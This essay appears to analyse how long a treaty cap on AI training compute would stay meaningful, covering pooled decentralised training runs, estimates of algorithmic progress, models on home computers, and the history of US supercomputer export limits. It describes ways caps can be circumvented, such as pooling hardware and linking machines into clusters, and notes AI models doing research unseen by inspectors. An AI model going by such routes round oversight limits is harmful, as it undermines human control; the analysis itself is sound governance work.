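| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 |

If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, the largest run would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run of the year, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped training it after two days to save money, so it used about 1% as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

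One year is too little evidence to conclude that growth has ended, because there are few pooled runs and a single well-funded project could restore the trend. But some developers have turned to other work. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announces that the network that trained Consilience will run experiments to choose data and settings for future models. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition that replaced pooling. Participants separately tried to improve the current best model, and the winner's version became the next starting point.

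Runs that include consumer hardware grew quickly for a while. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three of the company's runs. The second, Pluralis-8B, used 17 times as much computation as the first had eight months earlier. The third was smaller because it was mainly a test of new software.

Under a treaty, these runs are more relevant than Covenant-72B, whose participants were each expected to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Eight B200s exceed the cluster limit in MIRI's draft, so inspectors would monitor each participant's hardware. Pluralis-8B, the largest run in the table that relied mostly on consumer GPUs, used 37 times less compute than MIRI's cap allows and about 18,000 times less than Grok 4, but it would still have needed approval under the draft.

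The models are better than a sceptic might have expected. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 70B did better on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in their data and training recipes. Training data improved between 2023 and 2026, so the comparison could hide a sizeable loss from pooling hardware. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, said that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

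Pooling may be more useful for improving existing models than for training new ones. In much of today's post-training, a model attempts many problems and the successful attempts are reinforced. Separate machines can generate these attempts without constant contact, and more than 800 did so in 2025 for a model called INTELLECT-2. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues note that the training method itself may have been at fault. The central pool could do 10^23 FLOP of useful work, the draft's limit for existing models, in about four days, and the low pool could do it in just over six months.

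### If the frontier stands still

Epoch AI estimated that pooled runs would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years, or about mid-2031, if pooled runs kept growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold. It doubted that pooled runs would keep growing that fast, and concluded that they were unlikely to match the computing power of frontier runs this decade.

That estimate assumes frontier training runs keep growing. The gap between them and pooled runs then shrinks fourfold a year, so a catch-up time of five and a half years implies an initial gap of about 2,000-fold. If a treaty froze the frontier and pooled runs kept growing at the same rate, the gap would shrink 20-fold a year and close in two and a half years, around mid-2028.

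Growth in 2026 makes such an early date hard to believe. The table starts from Covenant-72B at the end of 2026 and shows how long pooled runs would take to reach a fixed target at different growth rates. It does not include the discount for separate copies, so a pooled run that matched Grok 4 in FLOP would still produce a weaker model.

| Growth in the largest pooled run | Cap in MIRI's draft | Grok 4 | Estimated frontier at the end of 2026 |
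|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | 3 months | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 5-fold a year | 6 months | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 2-fold a year | 1.1 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 25% a year | 3.3 years | 31 years | 42 years |

Growth of 20-fold a year has to come mainly from recruiting more machines, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI thought it could last another three to six years. If that growth resumed, pooled runs would reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for a network the size of Folding@home, in about 15 months. If membership then stayed stable, the pool would grow only as fast as its members' hardware. At 25% a year, closing the remaining 25-fold gap to Grok 4 would take another 14 years, so the match would come in about 2042. This is close to the central estimate of 2044, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both figures use Folding@home to estimate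 how many people would join.

A treaty could also change who is interested in pooling. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to ignore pooled training because they can build data centres, which are more efficient. If they could no longer use those data centres for large runs, some of their engineers and investors might turn to pooled training, which now attracts only small companies. But pooled projects have so far depended on recruiting in public, and a ban would make that very difficult. In countries that enforce the treaty, this difficulty would probably outweigh the added interest. In a country that stayed outside the treaty, a pooled project could recruit as openly as before.

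## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

The matching dates so far compare amounts of computation, but a cap is meant to limit what AI can do. A developer can match a model's capability with less training compute. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Less than three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10^24, about 130 times less. Both models score at least 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. The scores come from the data behind MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's treaty.

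This is an extreme case, because many observers think xAI used more compute to make up for inefficient methods. But better methods and training data lower the FLOP needed for a given capability every year, and a cap stated in FLOP does not adjust for that.

### How a fixed cap drifts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a run after t years is worth a larger run with the original methods:

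equivalent FLOP = actual FLOP × r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, then after five years a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP will match one that used 10^24 × 3^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, about half of Grok 4's total. To hold capability constant, the draft treaty's technical body would have to lower the cap to 4 × 10^21 FLOP by then. A run of that size is below the treaty's monitoring threshold, and sixteen H100s could complete it in three days.

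Limits on hardware also have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so inspectors have to monitor more and more hardware to detect training to the same level of capability. Scher and colleagues calculate that at this rate their own limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to 0.2, the speed of a single gaming card, after four. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

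### How fast requirements have fallen

The best-known estimate is about 3-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived it from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started with an equation that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

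loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow as methods improve:

effective N = N × e^(n × years), effective D = D × e^(d × years)

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e^(n + d) each year. In the best fit, it halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year.

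This rate covers only pre-training, and even the historical estimate is uncertain. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The equation also assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors called this criticism potentially devastating.

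*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) replaces loss with a single capability score that combines many tests. It assumes that

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with one training recipe at several sizes, give an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a fall in compute of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6-fold. The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Llama 2 implies 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the full range is from no progress at all to 50-fold.

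Scher estimates the rate without such an equation. For each of a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, he finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to their training compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute each year. A weighted average is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. One pair of models shows that such rates are possible. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model did better.

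Scher's estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given score range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the score. A critic replied that such scattered results make the method unreliable. Developers are also more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic disagreed more with the method than with this number, and forecast a 13-fold fall on the same measure for the year to September 2026.

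Several estimates are close to 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them, with halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is for the computation needed to run a model, not to train one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues inferred the latter in *The Price of Progress* (2026) from falling prices for openly published models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, but takes it from a 2024 study.

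The table shows, for each central rate, how long after Grok 4's release a run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 5.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, without distillation | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 3.5 |
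| Epoch AI's newsletter | Overall judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.7 |
| Scher | Overall judgement, catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.1 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference arises because the 3-fold figure leaves out post-training, where developers have recently made large gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. These models also use more compute for each answer, so some of the compute needed has moved from training to running them.

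Scher's rate is high partly because it measures catching up to capabilities that already exist. Once one company has shown that a capability is possible, others can copy its methods or train on its model's outputs (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, but Scher includes them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

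Scher's choice is right for matching a model made before a freeze, because a treaty would leave the old models available as teachers. But distillation mostly transfers abilities that a larger model already has, so it would largely stop contributing to progress once capped runs had matched the best models from before the freeze. A rate of 20-fold a year would then be a poor basis for predicting further progress.

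Better data may lower the compute needed more than better algorithms do. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, it rose almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that most of the gain came from filtering training text more carefully and generating new text for the tasks developers care about.

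The remaining explanation is that some methods help more in larger runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Including published estimates for the innovations they could not test, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the trend from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

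Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and extrapolating to 10^22 FLOP gives 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text also helps more at larger scale. Together with smaller changes, these two bring the total gain to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and they account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. But the largest experiments used only around 10^18 FLOP, so the total depends on extrapolating at least ten-thousandfold in compute. The experiments also did not test improvements in data.

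A developer training with 10^24 FLOP under MIRI's cap would already benefit from these methods. But if training runs could not get larger, the methods' advantage would stop growing, and further progress would require new discoveries or better data. The measured rates of algorithmic progress would then overstate how quickly models trained under a fixed cap improve.

### Would a cap slow new discoveries?

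Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a cap could slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs. Barnett (2025), another of the treaty's drafters, estimated how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and calculates how much compute the experiments took from the publications that introduced them.

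Many algorithmic innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the first transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about 42 minutes. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total compute, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

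The count includes only published experiments that worked, not failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, post-training, or whatever companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so some of the innovations that used more than the cap allows might have appeared anyway. The compute used to develop a typical innovation also grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might then matter much more than it would have in the past.

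Compute matters more in a calculation with the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model for forecasting AI progress. In its default forecast, AI can take over the coding work in AI research in 2030. One of the model's developers recalculated that date assuming that compute for both training and experiments stops growing. If growth stops at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, because companies would by then have far more compute and be much closer to the goal. The later halt is more realistic, since 2027 is weeks away and no treaty is in force.

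The calculation assumes that compute for experiments would otherwise grow about 3-fold a year, slowing to 2-fold by 2030, while the number of researchers grows more slowly. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much compute would multiply research effort by 2.5, while a hundred times as many researchers would multiply it by only two or three. On these numbers, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort, so halting compute growth would leave 30%. Algorithmic progress would slow gradually towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about 50% over the first twelve years. The loss of larger training runs would roughly double the delay.

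The two results conflict less than they seem to. Barnett looked at the compute needed for individual successes, whereas the AI Futures Model concerns the total supply of compute, including what researchers use on ideas that fail. Barnett's evidence is more relevant to a treaty that capped single runs but left companies their chips, because companies could still run any number of small experiments. The AI Futures Model is closer to a treaty that also stopped the supply of chips from growing. However, the figure of 2.5 is a judgement by people in the field, and nobody has observed how they would work during a long halt.

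If a halt did cut algorithmic progress in half, measured in doublings, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 1.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold. It would then be 11 years, instead of 5.7, before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4. At 30% of the usual progress, the compute needed would fall 1.4-fold a year and the wait would be 19 years. Both rates are slower than the recent record of catching up, and copying known methods takes few experiments, so the wait could be much shorter.

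### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues don't expect a cap to be enough, so Article VIII of their draft also restricts AI research. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, as well as pooled training and methods for evading the FLOP thresholds. An international office would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and prevent prohibited research, which they could not fund, teach or publish themselves. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

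If algorithmic progress keeps cutting the compute needed for a given AI capability 3-fold each year, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, which is around two years of progress at once. Another jump like it could leave inspectors little time to react. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

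The drafters themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". One difficulty is deciding which work to restrict. If Epoch AI is right that most progress comes from data, a ban would have to cover routine work such as filtering text and writing practice problems, which developers of permitted medical or scientific models also do. A ban on new research also does little to stop the spread of methods that companies already use in secret, because a former employee could explain them to someone else without doing any new research.

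The draft also faces legal objections. Its main precedent is the American law that since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. It is still unsettled whether that law can apply to private citizens, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. The drafters also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but reply that superintelligence controlled by one company would concentrate power far more.

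To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors of approved training runs would allow only known methods and treat unfamiliar ones as evidence of illegal research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, up to twenty times a year. But these inspections would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories.

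The number of people to watch depends on how much expertise illegal research takes. The drafters think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, and states could plausibly keep track of them. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. A large secret project would probably attract attention. The drafters concede that a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and interviews with well-known scientists could easily miss them. The restrictions would therefore work better against the large, well-funded teams behind most recent progress than against a small group developing a new kind of AI, which the drafters fear most.

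### AI models as researchers

MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models, and a sufficiently capable model could invent better training methods without any new training run. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder to detect than training, because inspectors would have to know what a model was working on. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A treaty that started later would leave more capable models in use, perhaps including some that can do this work, and the drafters give this as a reason to stop early.

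Much then depends on whether AI research by AI would speed itself up. Economists of AI describe this with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate without more hardware. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume efficiency grows 3-fold a year and would be higher if it grew 10-fold. But they also include gains that may have come from larger training runs instead of research, which would make the estimates too high. The newsletter's author is inclined to doubt a runaway acceleration and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

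If hardware stopped growing, algorithmic progress would be harder to accelerate, because AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour raises research effort at most 15-fold. That is still a large increase, so a treaty that let capable models run freely could lose much of what it gained by limiting compute.

### Models on home computers

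Inspectors can monitor a model in a data centre, but not one on somebody's gaming PC. Epoch AI compared the best openly published models that fit on one top gaming graphics card with the best models anywhere, using data up to August 2025. The models that fit on one card were 6.3 to 7.4 months behind on three measures of test performance and 12.4 months behind on a ranking by users. The gap may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

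The comparison covers running a finished model, which takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI checked whether each model would fit in the card's memory. A model compressed to 4-bit numbers takes about half a byte per parameter, so an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes can run one with about 40 billion parameters. Training the same model at 16 bytes per parameter would take 640 gigabytes, the memory of twenty such cards.

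Computation is an even larger obstacle. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in the comparison, took a little under 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A gaming card with a third of an H100's speed would need around 70 years to do that much computation, even if it used 8-bit arithmetic and sustained half its rated speed. The card's owner can run the model at home only because Alibaba trained it in a data centre and released its weights.

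The 6-to-12-month lag therefore measures how quickly capabilities spread once a company has paid for the training, not how soon home users will be able to train a frontier model themselves. If a treaty froze the frontier, models that run at home might catch up with it fairly soon, provided that developers could still distil large models into small ones and publish them. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have fitted under MIRI's cap, though it would have needed approval. Once they had caught up, home models could improve only as fast as training methods did. A cap would have to take effect before anyone published a model that was dangerous to run.

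## An earlier compute limit: US export controls on computers

Governments have already tried to hold a numerical limit on computing while hardware improved. From the early 1990s, the United States required exporters to get a licence before selling computers above a set speed to many foreign buyers. The aim was to keep rival states from using American machines to develop weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, and the government raised it almost a thousandfold in ten years.

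### The speed limit and the machines that reached it

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study, describes how the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for the first of these machines in January 1985 and concentrated on the fastest computers. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, had agreed in 1984 to control exports jointly. They first listed about ten machines by name, then switched to a speed threshold in 1991.

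The United States set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, without running a program. They took the number of operations each processor could perform in a second, adjusted it for the length of the numbers it worked on, and combined the results if the machine had several processors. An H100 would rate 989 million MTOPS before that adjustment, about 5,000 times the highest limit the United States set in MTOPS.

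The limits in the table come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, and from *Export Controls* (2000) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. From 1996 on, the limits shown are those for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed no licence to sell to Western Europe or Japan, but could sell almost nothing above the limit to Iran, Iraq or Libya. The last column adds hardware figures from the same two reports and from Goodman and colleagues.

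| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Other hardware at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations above the limit by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold servers at about 4,200 in mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Servers forecast to reach 7,600 in 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of ordinary computers at up to 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | – |
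| August 2000 | 28,000 | Single mass-market chips at 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers at 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New unit, weighted teraflops | Most new desktops at 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |

One of the first products to cross the limit was a professional workstation. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee urged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. By 2004, most new desktop computers were 31 to 62 times as fast as the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer, and many also exceeded the 1996 limit.

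The limit nearly doubled each year between 1992 and 2002, much faster than the 33% a year at which GPU price-performance later improved. Faster chips explain only part of this growth. Officials based the limit on the largest computer they considered ordinary, and manufacturers kept putting more processors into ordinary computers. In August 2000, officials set the limit just above an eight-processor computer, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, that they expected to be widely available within months. In January 2002, they raised it to allow a popular 32-processor server. The server's rating was 7.3 times that of the eight-processor computer because it had 4 times as many processors and each was about 1.8 times as fast.

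### The two-bound test

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to choose a limit from evidence instead of waiting for complaints from industry. They started from three conditions. Some important military problems must require fast computers, some rival countries must be able to use such computers for them, and governments must be able to control who gets the machines. Without the first two there is no reason for a limit, and without the third there is no way to enforce one. A useful threshold therefore has to lie between two bounds:

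fastest computer that governments cannot control < threshold < least computing power that the protected applications need

The lower bound also accounts for any computers that rival countries can build themselves, if those are faster. It rises as computers on the market improve. The computing power needed for a given application tends to fall as programs improve, although new applications that need more may appear. If the lower bound exceeds the computing power needed for every application that matters, no threshold can work.

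To estimate the lower bound, the study looked at how hard each kind of computer was to track. Small machines are easy to move, and a maker that sells through dealers may not know who has them. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrades were also a problem, because owners could add processors to some computers without the maker's help. In 1994, Silicon Graphics sold one such server with two processors for $128,000. The same model with all 18 processors cost $1.2 million.

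Goodman and colleagues assumed that such servers became uncontrollable about two years after going on sale, when owners started to resell them. This put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They expected it to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They acknowledged that two years might be too long, since manufacturers often made 70 to 90% of a model's sales in that time. With a one-year delay, the lower bound would have reached the higher levels sooner.

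Computers built in Russia, China and India were slower than these servers, so they did not determine the lower bound. But India's experience shows how controls can encourage domestic production. Its weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by such conditions and by high prices, built their own machine from commercially available chips and introduced it in 1992. Its peak speed was 1.5 billion operations per second, roughly eight times the American limit of 195 MTOPS.

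The upper bound was harder to estimate. The researchers reviewed about 700 American military applications, mostly from existing databases, and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked what the least powerful computer was that would do the job, a question that engineers who always wanted faster machines were not used to considering. One group of applications, including the development of acoustic sensors and some radar processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000.

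Most applications needed much less computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS computer. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the computing power needed for basic nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, the traditional reasons for the policy, could no longer be controlled. Their study took only three months, and they admitted that their data on applications were poor.

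In 1995, a threshold between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS could still protect the group of applications at 7,000 and everything above it. The forecast implied that this range would disappear in 1997, after which the government would have to stop protecting that group and protect the applications at 10,000 instead. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year. The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 in January 1996 and kept it there until July 1999, about two years after ordinary servers were forecast to exceed it.

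### How the auditors judged the policy

In 1998, GAO first questioned whether the lower bound was as high as the government believed. *Export Controls* found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. The spread of faster machines therefore depended partly on what the United States allowed its own companies to sell. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", so officials had a lot of freedom to decide when a limit was out of date.

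Two years later, GAO's main objection was that buyers could link many legal computers. Goodman and colleagues had left such clusters out of their lower bound because the networks between machines were slow. In one weather-forecasting test, a cluster ran four times slower than a single 500-MTOPS Cray processor and gained little from more than eight machines. By 2000, according to GAO, people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the new limit of 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost.

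GAO concluded that the controls were "ineffective" because they applied to individual machines. The rating of 70,000 exaggerates what a cluster could do, since MTOPS did not count the time machines spend exchanging results. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems could not be divided among machines, and some battlefield systems needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them. Industry experts estimated that about 300 of the specialised computers used for such work were sold each year, few enough that controlling them might still have been worthwhile.

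None of the 12 alternatives that GAO collected was clearly better. Counting processors would be simpler than calculating MTOPS but would not stop clustering. Restricting network equipment might stop it, but factories around the world already made that equipment. Tying the limit to a published list of the 500 fastest computers would make it rise automatically. Exporters could also fit machines with remote monitors, but owners might tamper with the monitors, and officials doubted that a monitor could show what a computer was being used for.

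GAO also found that the government had not fully assessed the military uses of the computers it was making easier to export. A 1997 law required the president to report on the military uses of computers up to each new limit. The report for August 2000 covered 22 such uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172. Of those 172, 47 ran on computers between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO again concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

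MTOPS also measured performance poorly. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, and GAO later criticised the unit for ignoring memory speed and the connections between processors. In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced it with weighted teraflops (US Department of Commerce, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, 2006). The new unit counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited scientific simulations but leaves out arithmetic on the shorter numbers used in AI training.

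The controls may still have achieved something despite GAO's verdict. Goodman and colleagues argued that the policy also succeeded if it made rivals pay more, wait longer or settle for worse equipment, and they knew of few cases in which communist states had secretly acquired and used Western supercomputers during the Cold War. But GAO's audits do not measure how long the later controls delayed anyone, so they are better evidence of whether the limit could deny computing power than of how much delay it caused.

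### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a training cap, which restricts what anyone may do with a computer, the American controls restricted who could buy one. They left a large legal market in friendly countries, from which machines could reach restricted buyers. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military institute in 1997. A treaty that applied everywhere would leave fewer places to buy a large unmonitored cluster. But its inspectors would have to check how owners used their machines for years after the sale, which is harder than checking the sale itself.

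The two policies also create different commercial pressures. American companies wanted higher limits because they feared losing sales to foreign competitors, though those sales were fairly small. In 2004, China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of such exports. A worldwide cap would not favour one country's companies over another's, but it would threaten far more revenue, including tens of billions of dollars a year from Nvidia's AI chip sales. It would also weaken chipmakers' incentive to keep improving their products. The American policy preserved that incentive because it did not restrict sales within the United States.

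The most important difference between the export controls and a training cap is their purpose. The United States used export controls to stay ahead of its rivals. Whenever ordinary computers caught up with the limit, it could raise the limit and still deny rivals the fastest machines, because those were improving too. A training cap is meant to stay below the amount of computation that makes AI dangerous. That amount does not rise when chips improve, and it falls when training methods improve, so officials could not solve the same problem by raising the cap.

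Some lessons apply despite these differences. A limit on individual machines fails once owners can link them, and MIRI's draft avoids this in principle by counting chips that work together over any network. The number of machines in circulation and the ease of upgrading them can matter more to inspectors than their speed. A limit also needs regular review. All seven changes to the MTOPS limit between 1992 and 2002 relaxed it, whereas officials under a treaty would have to tighten limits as training methods improved, taking permission away from people who already had it.

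Reviews also have to cover both bounds. American officials could learn the speed of new servers from manufacturers' plans, and they raised the limit on that evidence. They did much less to find out what rivals could do with the faster machines. A treaty body could easily make the same mistake, because chip prices are public but nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous.

Enforcement can fall behind as well. In January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

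## How long a cap stays meaningful and what would extend it

A training cap is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. It stays meaningful as long as training one takes more hardware than anyone can hold unnoticed. Nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, so the projections here use Grok 4's run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as a reference point. Grok 4 caused no catastrophe, so a dangerous run with the same methods would presumably have to be larger.

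### Hardware and algorithms together

With $500,000 of hardware bought in 2025, an owner can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, 1,000 times less than Grok 4's run. Suppose that the computing power the owner can hold grows by a factor h each year, while the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor r. The owner then has to wait

years = ln(gap) ÷ (ln h + ln r)

If hardware improves 37% a year, close to its past rate, and the FLOP needed falls 3-fold each year, the gap closes in 6.91 ÷ (0.315 + 1.099) ≈ 4.9 years.

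The table applies the formula to other rates. Its middle column assumes that research restrictions and a shortage of computing power for experiments cut algorithmic progress to a quarter of the 3-fold rate on a log scale. The FLOP needed then falls 1.32-fold a year, so four years of progress equal one year at the full rate. In the top row, the owner obeys MIRI's cluster limit, so h is 1.

| Hardware the owner may hold | No algorithmic progress | Quarter rate (1.32-fold a year) | Full rate (3-fold a year) |
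|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16 H100-equivalents | never | 25 years | 6 years |
| $500,000 worth, improving 10% a year | 72 years | 19 years | 6 years |
| $500,000 worth, improving 25% a year | 31 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| $500,000 worth, improving 37% a year | 22 years | 12 years | 5 years |

Algorithmic progress affects the result most. At the full rate, the gap closes in five or six years whatever happens to hardware. At 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's overall judgement of recent progress, the gap closes in about three years in every row.

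Hardware controls therefore gain much more time if research restrictions also work. Holding the owner to 16 H100-equivalents, instead of letting the hardware improve 37% a year, gains about a year and a half if algorithms progress at the full rate, so a treaty that limited clusters but not research would achieve little. If algorithms progress at a quarter of that rate, the same limit gains 13 years.

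The estimates also depend on how much computation a dangerous run needs. If it needed 100 times as much as Grok 4, the top row would rise from 25 years to 42 at the quarter rate, and from 6 to 10 at the full rate.

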